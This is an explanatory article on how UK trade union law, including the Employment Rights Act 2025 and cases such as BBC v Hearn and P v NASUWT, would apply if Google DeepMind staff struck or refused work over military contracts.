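Liguori meant a strike by the people who keep Gemini and its competitors running. A strike by researchers would take longer to have an effect. Gemini's users would notice nothing at first, though Google might release its next model later than planned. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had always got their way by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". A delay to Gemini could add to that cost, but only if enough of the people Gemini depends on took part.

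A research strike might be hard to detect because managers cannot easily tell whether a researcher is withholding ideas or has none. But a lawful strike could not be secret, because the unions would have to give Google notice.

A research strike would probably count in law as "industrial action short of a strike", because staff would carry on with the rest of their work. Strikes and action short of a strike are separate questions on a ballot paper, and a union that wants to keep both options open can ask both.

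### What the law protects

Workers who strike usually break their employment contracts, and a union that calls the strike induces the breach. Without legal protection, the union could face a damages claim from the employer or a court injunction stopping the strike before it started. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects a union that acts in connection with a "trade dispute" and follows the rules on ballots and notice.

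Section 244 defines a trade dispute as a dispute between workers and their employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to subjects listed in the Act's general definition of collective bargaining. These include terms of employment, the allocation of work and discipline. Staff can therefore strike over matters on which the CAC could not make Google negotiate.

The list also includes recognition, so the CWU and Unite could ballot their members now on a strike over Google's refusal to recognise them. Legally, this would be one of the safest subjects for them to strike over. Doing so might be poor tactics, though, because they may soon need the votes of colleagues who dislike strikes.

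Strikers must be in dispute with their own employer. If Google UK Limited employs DeepMind's staff, they cannot have a trade dispute with the Pentagon or the Israeli government. The 1992 Act also does not protect sympathy strikes in support of another employer's workers. If staff of Google's American parent walked out over the Pentagon agreement, the unions could not lawfully call a strike by DeepMind's London staff just to support them.

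A dispute can concern events abroad, but only if its outcome is likely to affect the strikers in one of the listed respects. An engineer who wants to stop maintaining a service for the Israeli army could meet this condition, but a colleague who objects to the war probably could not if their job would stay the same whatever Google decided.

### The BBC and the Cup Final

The closest precedent is a 1977 dispute at the BBC, which planned to broadcast football's Cup Final via a satellite over the Indian Ocean that viewers in South Africa could receive. The broadcasting staff's union opposed apartheid, and its members threatened not to transmit the signal.

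In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), a union objected to where a BBC broadcast would go, but had not asked for any change to its members' terms of employment. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute and granted an injunction against the union.

Lord Denning suggested that the union could have asked for a contract clause under which its members were "not bound to take part" in broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had refused the clause, or refused to negotiate about it, "that might be a trade dispute", which could have changed the result. He also thought that terms of employment included unwritten terms that both sides followed in practice, so an informal understanding might have been enough.

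If DeepMind's staff struck to end Google's contracts with the US or Israeli military, they would be in much the same position as the BBC's staff. Their demand for a right to refuse projects is very close to Denning's clause. But he said only "might", and the court did not have to decide the point because the union had never asked for such a clause.

### A strike for the right to refuse

The unions could ask Google to add a term to employment contracts saying that nobody has to work on a military project. If Google refused and the members voted to strike, the unions could rely on Denning's suggestion and on a stronger authority from 2003.

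That case began when a school's governors reinstated a disruptive pupil whom the headmaster had expelled. The teachers voted 26 to none for industrial action and refused to teach the pupil, who went to court to stop them. Opponents of the action argued that a trade dispute could be about the rules of a job but not about whether to obey a particular instruction. The House of Lords rejected this distinction. Thompsons' *P v NASUWT [2003] UKHL 8 (House of Lords)* quotes Lord Bingham, who said the definition of a trade dispute covered disputes about "the job the employees are employed to do".

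An instruction to adapt Gemini for a classified military network also concerns the job an engineer does. But the comparison is imperfect, because the teachers objected to how the pupil affected their own working day, while DeepMind's staff mainly object to what armies might do to people elsewhere.

Google's best argument would be that the contract clause was a pretext for a political aim. The House of Lords considered a similar argument in *Universe Tankships Inc of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation*, in which a union had boycotted a ship until its owners paid into a welfare fund. Lord Cross said that a union cannot create a trade dispute by demanding a contract term if the quarrel "in reality has no connection with terms and conditions of employment". The judges discussed a hypothetical union that made a shipowner contribute to a guerrilla fund, which would not have been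 a trade dispute even if the union had demanded that the payment be written into every sailor's contract.

A right to refuse military work has more to do with employment than a payment to guerrillas does, because it would change what staff have to do. But the test has become stricter since both cases. In the 1970s a dispute only had to be "connected with" terms of employment, but it must now relate "wholly or mainly" to them or to another listed subject.

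The Court of Appeal applied the stricter test in 1983 to telephone engineers who refused to connect a private competitor to British Telecom's network. The engineers feared for their jobs, but the court thought their union was mainly fighting the government's plans to open up the industry. It said judges should consider the reasons for a dispute as well as the event that set it off.

Staff have publicly demanded that Google end military use of its AI, and the organisers still intend to press that demand if they win recognition. Google could cite the demand, and a judge could conclude that the clause was part of a campaign against the military agreements.

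The dispute is probably about employment if the unions would call off the strike once Google granted the clause letting staff refuse military work, and probably political if they would carry on until Google cancelled a contract. The unions would therefore do better to ask Google formally for the right to refuse, wait for an answer, and keep the demand to cancel contracts out of the dispute. They should also define military projects narrowly enough for the clause to affect work that the strikers might have to do.

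Even a well-drafted demand could fail in court. According to Old Square Chambers, a group of barristers, a judge granted an injunction against a series of strikes in September 1998, six days before they were due to start. He found no dispute about current terms and said the action had "a wholly political flavour". The Court of Appeal upheld the injunction on the narrower ground that the union wanted guarantees about work for a future employer. DeepMind's staff, by contrast, would be asking their current employer to change their current contracts.

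The Employment Rights Act 2025 left the limit on political strikes in place. In July 2026 Gawain Little, leader of the General Federation of Trade Unions, was still calling for "the right to strikes over what are deemed political issues" (Morning Star, *Employment Rights Act does not go far enough, Miners’ Gala hears*, 2026).

### Balloting the members

The 2025 Act made it easier to organise a lawful strike. Most of the changes took effect on 18 February 2026, and new voting methods followed on 25 August.

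| Rule | Before the changes | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting method | Post only | Post, online or at work |
| Minimum turnout | 50% | 50% |
| Notice to the employer before a ballot | 7 days | 7 days |
| Notice to the employer before action | 14 days | 10 days |
| How long a successful ballot lasts | 6 months | 12 months |
| Special protection from dismissal | Normally the first 12 weeks of action | The whole period of action |

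Pinsent Masons notes that the longer mandate applies only to ballots that opened on or after 18 February. Any future ballot at DeepMind would therefore qualify.

Each union ballots only the members it expects to call out on strike. Non-members cannot vote, although they can in a recognition ballot. The CWU and Unite would each have to win their own ballot before calling a strike.

A majority of those voting must support the action, and at least half of the members entitled to vote must take part. Suppose the CWU balloted 300 members, of whom 140 voted yes and 20 voted no. The strike could go ahead, because most voters supported it and turnout was 53%. If the 20 opponents had not voted, turnout would have been 47% and the ballot would have failed.

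Parliament has provided for the end of the 50% turnout rule but has not set a date. Ministers must first consider how electronic and workplace voting affect ballots, according to Slaughter and May's *From roadmap to reality*. Unite, one of the two unions at DeepMind, wants them to move faster. Its general secretary, Sharon Graham, joined the leader of Unison in urging the business secretary to scrap the rule, as Mahmood (2026) reported on 4 December in *Union leaders urge business secretary to scrap 50% turnout rule*. Their appeal concerned public sector pay, but the rule applies to private companies too.

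Online voting should help the unions reach the threshold among staff who work partly from home. Littler's *UK trade union roundup* says that recognition ballots will not allow online voting until some time in 2027, so DeepMind's staff might be able to vote online on a strike before they can do so on union recognition.

If Google received notice of a strike ballot on Monday 11 January 2027, voting could open on 18 January. If voting closed on 8 February and the unions gave notice of action the next day, staff could strike from 19 February. The mandate would last until 7 February 2028. On this timetable, a strike could start before a recognition ballot could realistically end.

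Small accidental mistakes do not necessarily invalidate a ballot. The union at the school had accidentally left two members out of the vote, and the House of Lords still found the action lawful. Thompsons adds that a union may call on members who joined after the ballot to strike, which would help the CWU and Unite if they kept recruiting.

Dismissing someone for taking part in protected industrial action is now automatically unfair however long the action lasts, as Peninsula's *Trade union changes under ERA 2025 now in force* explains. The 2025 Act also provides for protection against lesser penalties, but leaves ministers to specify which ones. Strikers still lose their pay, and staff on a research strike could lose all of it even if they did most of their normal work, because an employer that refuses to accept partial work doesn't have to pay for it.

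### Refusing to work without a ballot

An engineer who individually refuses to work on a military project has none of the special protection that strikers have. Employees must normally follow their employer's lawful and reasonable instructions, and an employer can treat a refusal as misconduct. The teachers had the same duty (Daniel Barnett Employment Law, 2003), but they acted through their union after a ballot.

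Google could move the engineer to other work, give a warning or, in a serious case, dismiss them. A dismissed engineer could claim unfair dismissal, but a tribunal might well find that Google had acted reasonably, particularly if military work was a normal part of the job. The engineer's case would be stronger if Google could easily have given the work to someone else.

Newer staff will gain some protection on 1 January 2027, when the service an employee usually needs to claim unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months. CWU Eastern No5 Branch also told its members in *Changes to the Employment Rights Act* (2026) that employees will have six months instead of three to bring most tribunal claims about events on or after 1 October 2026.

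The engineer might also claim discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which protects some philosophical beliefs and requires no minimum length of service. Google would probably reply that it objected to the refusal, not the belief.

A group that stops work without its union's backing can be worse off than one person acting alone. Under the 1992 Act, employees who take part in unofficial industrial action generally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. If 20 CWU members at DeepMind organised a research strike among themselves and the union disowned it, Google could dismiss them with little legal risk, though it would lose 20 researchers who are hard to replace.

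Liguori resigned, which required no ballot and carried no risk of dismissal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported her departure in October. Her resignation publicised the staff's objections, but she gave up her job and the campaign lost a supporter inside the company.
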